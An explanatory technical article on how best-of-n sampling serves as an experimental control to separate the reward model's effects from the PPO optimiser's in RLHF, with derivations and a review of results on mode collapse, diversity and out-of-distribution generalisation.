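# Best-of-n sampling as a control for the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback

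## The training pipeline and the question of which stage causes what

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices and score each output, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then changes the first model's weights so that its outputs score higher. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both went through this kind of training. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use the same scores, in which the language model writes n outputs and a program keeps the one that scores highest. Developers have mostly used best-of-n to get better answers, but it can also serve as an experimental control because it selects for high scores without changing the model's weights.

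A control is necessary because developers build an RLHF model in stages, and the last stage changes more than one thing at once.

### The three stages

The usual template for this training pipeline is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which was trained only to predict the next piece of internet text.

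The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they trained the model on about 13,000 prompts to imitate good responses written by contractors. For any prompt, the SFT model still gives every possible response some probability, so the same question asked twice can get two different answers. Researchers call a model viewed as a probability distribution over responses a policy.

InstructGPT's researchers next trained the reward model on human comparisons of responses. Comparing two answers is fairly easy, whereas writing an ideal one is slow, and for qualities like tone there may be no single right answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which someone asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change,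 so it is worth checking. The person prefers the second reply. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs like this one.

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. For a pair in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the training loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

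averaged over all the pairs. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that a person will choose $y_w$. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing.

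The scores are a rough proxy for human preferences. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted about 70% of the choices made by labellers who had not contributed training data.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, this used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and PPO adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable while limiting the size of each update. This stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. After the whole pipeline, labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

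The leading laboratories no longer train their models this way. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) dates the single three-stage pipeline to 2022 and 2023. In 2024, open recipes followed SFT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025, and in 2026 recipes have split training across many specialist models. The older pipeline is useful for finding out which stage causes what, because it is simple enough to study stage by stage.

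### The objective and its exact optimum

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximising the score alone is a flawed objective, because the policy with the highest average score always produces the single top-scoring response, even if many others score nearly as well. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. They concede that for a task like summarisation, arguably only the best output matters, but a model that always gives the same response can no longer represent uncertainty.

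Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the SFT model, which the formulas below write as $\pi_0$. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become than it was under the SFT model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the SFT model gives each of two replies half the time, and the trained policy always gives the first. That reply is now twice as probable, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. If the SFT model had given that reply only one time in a hundred, the divergence would be $\log 100$, or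 about 4.6 nats.

The full objective, for a given prompt, is the average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward a given departure from the SFT model has to earn. Unusually for a training objective, this one has an exact solution that fits on a line:

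$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Take the SFT model's probability for each response, multiply it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The result is well known, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives $r$ in terms of $\pi^*$, $\pi_0$ and $Z$. Putting that into the objective leaves

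$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

An invented case with three possible replies shows what the reweighting does.

| | Score | SFT model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
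|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 0.2% |
| Reply B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 5% |
| Reply C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 95% |
| Average score | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.94 |
| KL from SFT model (nats) | | 0 | 0.30 | 2.02 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the probabilities become more even because the best replies happened to be rare. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 puts nearly all the probability on C. A reply that the SFT model never gives still has zero probability, whatever its score.

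A model could lose variety because the target distribution, which depends only on the SFT model, the scores and $\beta$, is itself narrow. It could also lose variety because PPO poorly approximates a target that is varied enough. Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a bad target from approximating a good one badly. They also note that a target can be approximated by filtering the model's outputs instead of changing its weights.

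### Why comparing two models is not enough

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examines how the training stages affect a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) performance and output diversity. OOD performance is the quality of a model's outputs on inputs from a different source than its training inputs, such as news articles for a model that learned to summarise Reddit posts. Output diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another. A model asked for a bedtime story sixteen times might produce sixteen different plots, or the same plot with different names.

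Suppose an RLHF model writes better but less varied summaries of news articles than its SFT starting point. The RLHF model's outputs were scored by a reward model trained on thousands of human comparisons that the SFT model was not trained on. PPO also changed the RLHF model's weights over many updates, using text the policy generated. Either difference could explain the gain in quality or the loss of variety. Perhaps the reward model gives its top scores to one safe style, in which case any method that optimizes for those scores will lose variety. Or perhaps it scores many styles equally well, and PPO settled on whichever one earned high scores early in training. Comparing the SFT and RLHF models would give the same result in both cases, although the first calls for new preference data and the second for a new training algorithm.

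Even the supervised baseline may be influenced by the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score on validation data, so the model used to represent behavior before reinforcement learning had already been selected slightly for that score.

### The text-davinci-002 episode

In November 2022, *Mysteries of mode collapse* wrongly attributed mode collapse in OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 to RLHF, and its original title ended with the words "due to RLHF". The post, by a researcher who writes as janus, reported observations made at the AI safety company Conjecture. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers, or on one style, where many would be acceptable. When janus asked the model "are bugs real?", it repeatedly replied that there is no one answer to this question, often with more than 99% probability on the individual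 words. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favored 97, while the older model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities, did not help. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

But text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. Janus added a correction the same month, and OpenAI later described the training as supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The mistake was easy to make because OpenAI also used the name InstructGPT for its deployed models and mentioned their different training method only in a side note. Some people still hold this against the company. The post *openai lied about sft vs rlhf* calls OpenAI's conduct a clear case of lying, while a reply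 there attributes the confusion to documentation that was easy to misread.

The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of collapse, because *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes two policies that were in fact trained against a reward model. One, an OpenAI summarisation policy that was trained too far, summarised Reddit posts in a single template with recurring misspellings. The other comes from an anecdote by Paul Christiano about his time at OpenAI, where a team accidentally over-trained a policy on a reward for positive sentiment and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. Both kinds of training can therefore produce collapse, and the open question was whether RLHF produces more of it.

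In March 2023 a follow-up from Conjecture argued against the view that RLHF in particular causes mode collapse. It compared three OpenAI models: code-davinci-002, which had no instruction training; the supervised text-davinci-002; and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with PPO. It measured the entropy of each model's distribution over the next number, which reflects how evenly the model spread its probability. On janus's original prompt, the RLHF model did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, two from janus and two new ones imitating a Python session and a command line, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy. The follow-up also argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF's KL penalty limits how far entropy can drift from that of the starting model, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

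OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later showed that the model was less well calibrated after RLHF, meaning that the probabilities it gave to answers matched less closely how often those answers were right. In a note added after the report's release, the authors accepted this as an example of RLHF lowering entropy, and accepted that over-optimised policies also have low entropy. They still maintained that the phenomenon was less clear-cut than people on the forum believed, and that they knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning.

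That narrower claim seems fair, but the measurements behind it cover only a handful of prompts and look at the choice of one number. A commenter objected, citing the wedding parties, that a story's next word can vary freely at every step while the story still reaches the same ending, so entropy at a single step may miss the kind of collapse people complain about. The training histories are a bigger problem. Text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate outputs that people selected from earlier OpenAI models, some of which may themselves have gone through RLHF, and text-davinci-003 may have passed through the same supervised stage before PPO, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the "supervised" model and the "RLHF" model had in common.

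Later work avoids this by using models with a known training history. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base version of Mistral-7B, an open model, with a version trained with SFT and a version trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version is significantly miscalibrated, and the other two are better calibrated. That fits the GPT-4 report, though DPO is a different algorithm from PPO. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* studies models from a controlled fine-tuning setup and finds that supervised and reward-based steps affect different kinds of diversity.

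Even when a model's training history is known, it can be hard to tell which part of the training caused a given behaviour. An SFT model and an RLHF model with the same base and data still differ in two ways, because RLHF uses a reward model and also updates the weights further. Separating these effects requires a third condition that uses the reward model without further weight updates. Best-of-n sampling from the SFT model does this, so Kirk and colleagues added it to their comparison.

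## How best-of-n sampling isolates the reward model

For each prompt, best-of-n draws $n$ independent responses from the SFT model and outputs the one the reward model scores highest.

Kirk and colleagues used $n = 16$, as earlier work had, because it balanced performance against compute. Each answer requires generating and scoring sixteen samples, which they say is why developers rarely use the method in practice.

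*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already used best-of-$n$ sampling to compare scorers. It sampled summaries from one 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, with $n$ as high as 2,048, and selected among them using either one of three reward models or ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Selecting by ROUGE did significantly worse, and its results seemed to degrade much faster as $n$ grew. Because the same model wrote all the candidates, the difference had to come from the scorer. Kirk and colleagues instead keep the scorer fixed and vary the method that uses it.

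### The distribution that selection produces

Best-of-n changes no weights, but it is still a policy because it produces each possible response to a prompt with some probability. That probability has a simple formula.

Suppose no two responses to a prompt have the same score. For a response $y$, let $F(y)$, its quantile under the reward model, be the probability that a fresh response from the SFT model scores no higher than $y$. A response with $F(y) = 0.9$ scores at least as high as 90% of the SFT model's responses to that prompt.

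The program outputs $y$ when $y$ is the best of the $n$ draws. The draws are independent, so the probability that all of them score no higher than $y$ is $F(y)^n$. That includes cases in which $y$ never came up and every draw scored strictly lower, which happens with probability $(F(y) - \pi_0(y|x))^n$. Subtracting those cases leaves

$$\pi_n(y|x) = F(y)^n - \big(F(y) - \pi_0(y|x)\big)^n.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this exact form. Any particular long response is very improbable, and when $\pi_0(y|x)$ is tiny the difference is close to

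$$\pi_n(y|x) \approx n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_0(y|x).$$

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, derive the second formula directly by treating the responses as a continuum. Selection multiplies each response's original probability by $nF^{n-1}$. At $n = 16$, only the top 17% of responses become more probable. The factor is 16 for the highest-scoring response, 3.3 for one at the 90th percentile, 0.21 for one at the 75th and about 1/2,000 for one at the median.

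Best-of-$n$ sampling can make a response at most $n$ times as probable as it is under the SFT model, so a response that the SFT model never gives still has probability zero.

The factor also depends only on the response's rank, which makes best-of-n useful as a control. Suppose the SFT model writes half its bedtime stories about dragons and half about ships, and the scores are unrelated to the subject. Half the stories selected by best-of-16 will still be about dragons. If instead more than 90% are about dragons, then dragon stories must be over-represented among the high scorers. The same shift under PPO wouldn't guarantee this, since PPO may settle on whichever subject happened to score well early in training.

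### Win rate and KL divergence

The same reasoning gives the probability that best-of-n beats one fresh SFT response on the reward model's own score. Draw $n+1$ responses, give $n$ of them to best-of-n, and keep the last as the opponent. All of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest. The opponent wins only if it is the highest, which has probability $1/(n+1)$. Best-of-n therefore wins with probability

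$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or 94% at $n = 16$. A person comparing the same two responses may disagree with the reward model, so the human win rate can be much lower.

The KL divergence from the SFT model takes one more step. It is the average, over selected responses, of the logarithm of the factor $nF^{n-1}$, which is $\log n + (n-1)\log F$. The quantile of a fresh response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the quantile of the selected response is the largest of $n$ such numbers. It has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of its logarithm is

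$$\int_0^1 \log u \cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = -\frac{1}{n}.$$

The divergence is therefore

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.84 nats at $n = 16$. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats this quantity as a measure of how much optimisation has taken place.

| n | Responses that become more probable | Win rate | KL from SFT model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | top 50% | 66.7% | 0.19 |
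| 4 | top 37% | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | top 17% | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | top 6% | 98.5% | 3.17 |
| 1,024 | top 0.7% | 99.9% | 5.93 |

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every prompt.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is an upper bound. It overstates the divergence when the same response can appear more than once among the $n$ draws. Their simplest case is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, the policy always gives the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate $n/(n+1)$ is also only an upper bound.

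The error depends on how probable individual responses are. If none has a probability above $\delta$, the KL formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For example, if no response has a probability above 1 in 10,000, the error at $n = 16$ is below 0.05 nats. Summaries of a long post may well meet that condition, but short factual answers don't. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for the capital of France, the formula was already noticeably too high at about 20 samples.

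### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, in increasing order of score. If the SFT model produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their quantiles are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

Best-of-4 outputs A only if all four draws are A, which has probability $0.5^4$, or 0.06. It outputs B if no draw is C and at least one is B, which has probability $0.8^4 - 0.5^4$, or 0.35. It outputs C with the remaining probability, 0.59.

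| | SFT model | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Answer B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Answer C | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Exact KL from SFT model (nats) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.47 |
| KL by the formula (nats) | 0 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Win rate, with ties as half | 50% | 77% | 89% |
| Chance that two runs give the same answer | 38% | 47% | 95% |

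At $n = 16$ the exact divergence is well below the formula's 1.84 nats, because sixteen draws from three answers must include repeats. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, which is its value when C is certain.

If asked this question repeatedly, the SFT model would give a mixture of answers, while best-of-16 would almost always give C. Per-input diversity, the variety among outputs for the same input, collapses here without any weight updates, so a drop in it after RLHF is not by itself evidence that PPO caused it.

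Selection can also widen the distribution. If the SFT model gave A 90% of the time, B 8% and C 2%, and the reward model ranked C first and A last, best-of-4 would give them 66%, 27% and 8%, and the entropy would more than double, from 0.38 to 0.83 nats. Whether the distribution narrows or widens depends on whether the reward model favours answers that were already common. With long responses, it also depends on how much the high-scoring ones differ from one another. For example, sixteen summaries can all be different even if the best few share a tone and a length.

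Measuring per-input diversity under best-of-n requires many samples, because each output needs its own set of n. Generating sixteen best-of-16 outputs for one prompt takes 256 samples.

### Why best-of-n makes a clean reference

Some of the many ways to favour high-scoring responses change the SFT model more than necessary. Gui and colleagues compared best-of-n with the policy that has the highest possible win rate against the SFT model at a given KL divergence from that model.

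A policy's win rate is the average quantile of its responses, leaving ties aside. Maximising it under a KL penalty is therefore the RLHF objective again, with $F(y)$ in place of the raw score $r(x,y)$, and the solution has the same shape as before:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(c\,F(y)\big).$$

The constant $c$ sets how far the policy moves. Best-of-n multiplies each response's probability by $nF^{n-1}$ instead of $\exp(cF)$, and the two factors differ most when $n$ is small. Gui and colleagues found that even at $n = 2$, the win rate of best-of-n is less than one percentage point below the highest possible at the same divergence. Their formulas give a shortfall of about 0.4 points at $n = 4$ and 0.01 at $n = 16$.

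Some sensible selection rules have a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same divergence. Beirami and colleagues also analysed a rule that keeps drawing responses until one passes a fixed score. If the top share $w$ of responses passes, the rule's divergence is $\log(1/w)$ and its win rate is $1 - w/2$. At 1.84 nats, the divergence of best-of-16, it accepts the top 16% of responses and wins 92% of comparisons, compared with 94% for best-of-16. It does worse because it treats all responses above the threshold alike, whereas best-of-n favours the better ones among them.

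Best-of-n is a clean reference because almost all of its divergence from the SFT model helps raise its win rate. If PPO diverges much further and wins no more often, optimizing for the reward model's ranking did not require the extra divergence.

Gui and colleagues found an example in response length. They trained Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, with DPO and with IPO, a related method that also learns directly from comparisons. At settings where the resulting models won about as often as a model trained to imitate best-of-8, these methods nearly doubled the average response length, so longer responses were evidently not necessary for that win rate.

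Near-optimality here concerns KL divergence, however, and two policies at the same divergence can behave very differently. Gui and colleagues' own estimates of KL did not reflect large changes in length. Beirami and colleagues use a three-output model to show that policies with almost the same win rate and divergence can also be different distributions. In the example above, best-of-4 gives the answers 6%, 35% and 59% of the time, while the optimal policy with the same divergence gives them 8%, 30% and 62% of the time. Their win rates differ by about a tenth of a percentage point. The theorem therefore does not establish that best-of-n loses as little diversity as possible.

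Best-of-n targets the win rate, while PPO usually maximizes the average score. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them doesn't change its output as long as the order stays the same. PPO's objective also depends on the distances between scores. If a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2, the optimum of the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$ gives C 53% of the time. If C's score rises to 10, that share passes 99.9%, while best-of-4 still gives C 59% of the time. It is debatable whether the distances carry real information. Reward-model training assumes that people prefer the higher-scoring answer more reliably when the gap is larger, but Liu and colleagues note that in practice people may interpret a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it gives.

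The formulas so far also use the reward model to judge which response wins, although it only approximates what people want. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead measures success by win rate under people's true preferences. Earlier theory had found best-of-n suboptimal for achieving a high average true reward, but Sriraman and Block argue that such a reward may not exist where people only supply comparisons. They show that best-of-n is statistically optimal if $n is well chosen and the reward model rarely picks the wrong one of two typical responses from the starting model. If $n$ is too large, best-of-n starts to select responses that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. The main experiment used $n = 16$ because of precedent and cost, so the theorem does not establish that 16 is the right value.

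### The subtraction

With the third condition in place, the difference between the PPO and SFT models splits into two parts. Let $M$ be any measurement of a policy, such as its win rate on news articles or the diversity of its outputs. Then

$$M_{\text{PPO}} - M_{\text{SFT}} = \big(M_{\text{BoN}} - M_{\text{SFT}}\big) + \big(M_{\text{PPO}} - M_{\text{BoN}}\big).$$

The change from the SFT model to best-of-n comes from selecting by the reward model's scores, and researchers attribute it to the reward model. They attribute the further change from best-of-n to PPO to the optimiser. Suppose a diversity score is 0.60 for the SFT model, 0.50 for best-of-n and 0.20 for PPO. Researchers would attribute 0.10 of the total loss of 0.40 to the reward model and 0.30 to the optimiser.

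Kirk and colleagues apply this reasoning informally, comparing the three conditions without calculating shares. For example, they compare across-input diversity, which is how much single outputs for different inputs differ from one another.

The equation holds for any three numbers. Reading its brackets as causes takes several assumptions.

Best-of-n and PPO must use the same reward model, and it must suit both methods equally well. Even a shared reward model can suit one method better than the other. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used 113 reward models with best-of-16 sampling and 17 with PPO, starting from the same SFT model. A reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicted its best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87, but predicted its PPO results poorly. Some of the most accurate reward models often failed to improve the policy because they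 were built from a different line of models. PPO results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. In such cases, subtracting one method's result from the other's would wrongly attribute the effect of a mismatch between the reward model and the policy to the optimiser. Kirk and colleagues built their reward models and policies from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so this is less of a concern in their experiment.

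PPO also depends on the distances between scores, whereas best-of-n uses only their ranking. The second bracket therefore includes the effect of a different target as well as the effect of changing weights. Even a policy at the exact optimum of the RLHF objective would usually differ from best-of-n.

Both methods must also start from the same distribution, which requires the same sampling temperature as well as the same weights. Kirk and colleagues sampled best-of-n candidates at temperature 0.7, which favours the SFT model's more likely words, but give temperature 1 as the setting for their diversity measurements. If three possible next words had probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, a temperature of 0.7 would change these to about 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15, lowering the entropy from 1.03 to 0.96 nats before any selection. A difference between best-of-n at one temperature and an SFT model at another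 would include this effect.

The two methods must optimize the reward about equally strongly, or the second bracket will partly measure the difference in optimization strength. Developers set this strength through $n$ for best-of-n and through $\beta$ and the length of training for PPO, and these settings have no common unit. Matching the average score is not enough to ensure equal strength. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average score produced summaries of similar quality by human judgement, but PPO was further from the supervised model in KL. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, also find that quality follows a differently shaped curve under each method.

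The comparison also requires the reward model to work on similar inputs under both methods. PPO uses the reward model only during training, on training prompts, whereas best-of-n uses it on every test prompt. When the test prompts come from an unfamiliar source, best-of-n depends on how well the reward model scores unfamiliar text, while PPO depends on how well the policy carries over what it learned. The reward model also scores different responses under each method. In best-of-n they all come from the SFT model, but in PPO they come from a policy that is drifting away from it. A reward model can be reliable on the SFT model's responses and poor on those of the drifting policy.

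Finally, the subtraction is valid only if the reward model has the same influence under best-of-n as it has inside PPO, with the optimiser's effect added to it. That may well be false, since PPO can amplify a preference that has little effect under best-of-n. If the reward model slightly favours confident-sounding summaries, best-of-16 can make any one of them at most sixteen times as probable. PPO has no fixed cap, and repeated updates could make the confident style nearly universal. Subtracting would attribute most of that change to the optimiser, although it would not have happened without the reward model's bias. The three conditions cannot reveal this interaction, but it would help to add a fourth in which PPO updates the weights for just as long on scores that carry no information about quality.

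## Performance of supervised, best-of-n and PPO models on unfamiliar inputs

Kirk and colleagues compared the three conditions on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. They trained the summarisation models themselves but used instruction-following models that an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, had trained and released.

### Training the models

The summarisation models all started from LLaMA 7B. The SFT model learned from about 117,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary that its author had labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). The reward model learned from about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries, which OpenAI released with *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. PPO used the same posts as SFT, without the summaries.

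To save compute, the researchers froze the first 80% of the layers at every stage and updated only the rest. In three smaller models, freezing lowered performance by roughly as much as moving down one model size. For PPO, they set the KL coefficient $\beta$ to 0.05, based on OpenAI's experiments and their own early runs. Each PPO step used 256 new summaries. Training levelled off after about 250 steps, and they ended the run early.

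Kirk and colleagues tried three to five learning rates for each kind of model. They kept the SFT model with the lowest loss, the reward model with the highest accuracy and the PPO model with the highest reward, always on held-out data from the training distribution. This makes the test realistic, because a developer has no data from the unfamiliar inputs a model will receive later. The sampling temperature for best-of-16 may be a partial exception. They used 0.7 because a temperature of 1 did worse, and the comparison they show includes the out-of-distribution test set.

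### The test sets and the score

For summarisation, the OOD inputs were news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. For instruction following, the two OOD sets were AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions from several sources, and Sequential Instructions, which Kirk and colleagues made by asking OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for tasks with several connected steps. One task is to explain the renormalisation group in simple words, give three of its uses in theoretical physics and describe its relationship with scaling laws.

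GPT-4 compared each output with a reference output for the same input. A policy's score is the percentage of inputs on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's output. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution score minus the OOD score.

A better policy can have a larger gap between its in-distribution and OOD scores. Suppose an SFT model scores 30% in-distribution and 20% OOD, while a PPO model scores 50% and 35%. The PPO model is better on both, but its gap is 15 points and the SFT model's is 10. A policy that never beats the reference scores 0% on both, so it has no gap. "Generalises better" can therefore mean a higher OOD score or a smaller gap, and the results on these measures differed between the two tasks.

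### The main results

Kirk and colleagues published these scores as bar charts without printed values, so the table gives the order of the policies instead of percentages.

| Test set | Order by GPT-4 score | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (in-distribution) | Best-of-16, PPO, SFT | |
| CNN/DailyMail | Best-of-16, PPO, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm (in-distribution) | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | |
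| AlpacaEval | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | About equal for all three |
| Sequential Instructions | PPO, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for PPO |

SFT performed worst in every case. Kirk and colleagues were somewhat surprised that best-of-16 beat PPO at summarisation, but note that OpenAI had seen the same result with WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. They did not investigate why PPO beat best-of-16 at instruction following, and note only that the tasks and training procedures differ.

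Since the gaps on AlpacaEval were about equal, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare SFT outputs directly with those of PPO and best-of-16. Both policies did about 3.5 percentage points better against SFT on AlpacaEval than they had in-distribution. The researchers take this as a sign that both generalise better than SFT even on the easier OOD set.

Best-of-16 gained as much as PPO without any weight updates. This suggests that PPO's gain came from the reward model and that the optimiser added nothing further.

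But 3.5 points is a small change for test sets of this size. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) reused both sets in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* and count 1,033 in-distribution prompts and 805 from AlpacaEval. If Kirk and colleagues used all of them, the standard error of the change would be about 2 points. The two gains are also not independent evidence, because PPO and best-of-16 were both compared with SFT. If the SFT model happened to do badly on AlpacaEval, both would look better. Kirk and colleagues conclude more cautiously that PPO generalises about as well as SFT, or slightly worse, on the less difficult shifts.

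The results on Sequential Instructions are the clearest evidence for PPO. PPO had a smaller generalisation gap there than best-of-16, which suggests that the optimiser was responsible for the difference. This result is the main basis for the claim in Kirk and colleagues' abstract that RLHF generalises better than SFT, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger".

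Sequential Instructions is probably no further from the training data than AlpacaEval, however. Janiak and colleagues turned the prompts into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and measured how similar each test set's average vector was to that of the SFT training prompts. Sequential Instructions was the most similar at 0.150, followed by the in-distribution test set at 0.134 and AlpacaEval at 0.079. Its prompts are harder because they ask for several things at once, so PPO's advantage may have more to do with difficult instructions than unfamiliar ones. PPO had no advantage in the gap when the inputs changed from Reddit posts to news articles, which is clearly a large shift.

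### Where the drop on news articles comes from

In summarisation, the gap was the same for best-of-16 as for SFT. Writing $M$ for the GPT-4 score,

$$M^{\text{ID}}_{\text{BoN}} - M^{\text{OOD}}_{\text{BoN}} = M^{\text{ID}}_{\text{SFT}} - M^{\text{OOD}}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Moving two terms across gives

$$M^{\text{ID}}_{\text{BoN}} - M^{\text{ID}}_{\text{SFT}} = M^{\text{OOD}}_{\text{BoN}} - M^{\text{OOD}}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

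Selection by the reward model therefore added as many percentage points on news articles as on Reddit posts.

Kirk and colleagues explain this with the reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two summaries a person preferred, which was 75.8% for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles. People agree with one another about 70% of the time on Reddit summaries and 66% on news summaries, so noisier labels could account for nearly all of the fall. (A reward model can be more accurate than this rate of agreement because it learns from many people's choices, whereas a single labeller has quirks.) If the reward model is about as good on news as on Reddit, the lower score of best-of-16 must come from the SFT model, which writes worse candidate summaries for news articles. If the reward model had also deteriorated, the losses should have compounded and given best-of-16 a larger gap than SFT.

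The argument is plausible, but the accuracy figures are for pairs of summaries in OpenAI's dataset, while best-of-16 has to find the best of sixteen summaries by a single model, which are probably more alike and harder to rank. The effect of selection can also change even when the gain in percentage points stays the same, since going from 10% to 20% doubles the number of wins, while going from 40% to 50% increases it by only a quarter.

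A later experiment supports the idea that the SFT stage causes much of the drop. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the same two datasets with newer models and had GPT-5-nano compare each output with the reference. After SFT on Reddit posts alone, Llama-3.1-8B won 36% of the comparisons on news articles. Adding news articles and their summaries to the SFT data raised this to 57%, without any preference data. The same change raised OLMo-3-7B's win rate only from 39% to 40%, but its win rate had been only 4 points lower on news than on Reddit, so it had little to recover.

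### What a negative optimiser's share can mean

In summarisation, the optimiser's share of the improvement is negative both on in-distribution inputs and on news articles, which, taken literally, means that changing the weights made the summaries worse.

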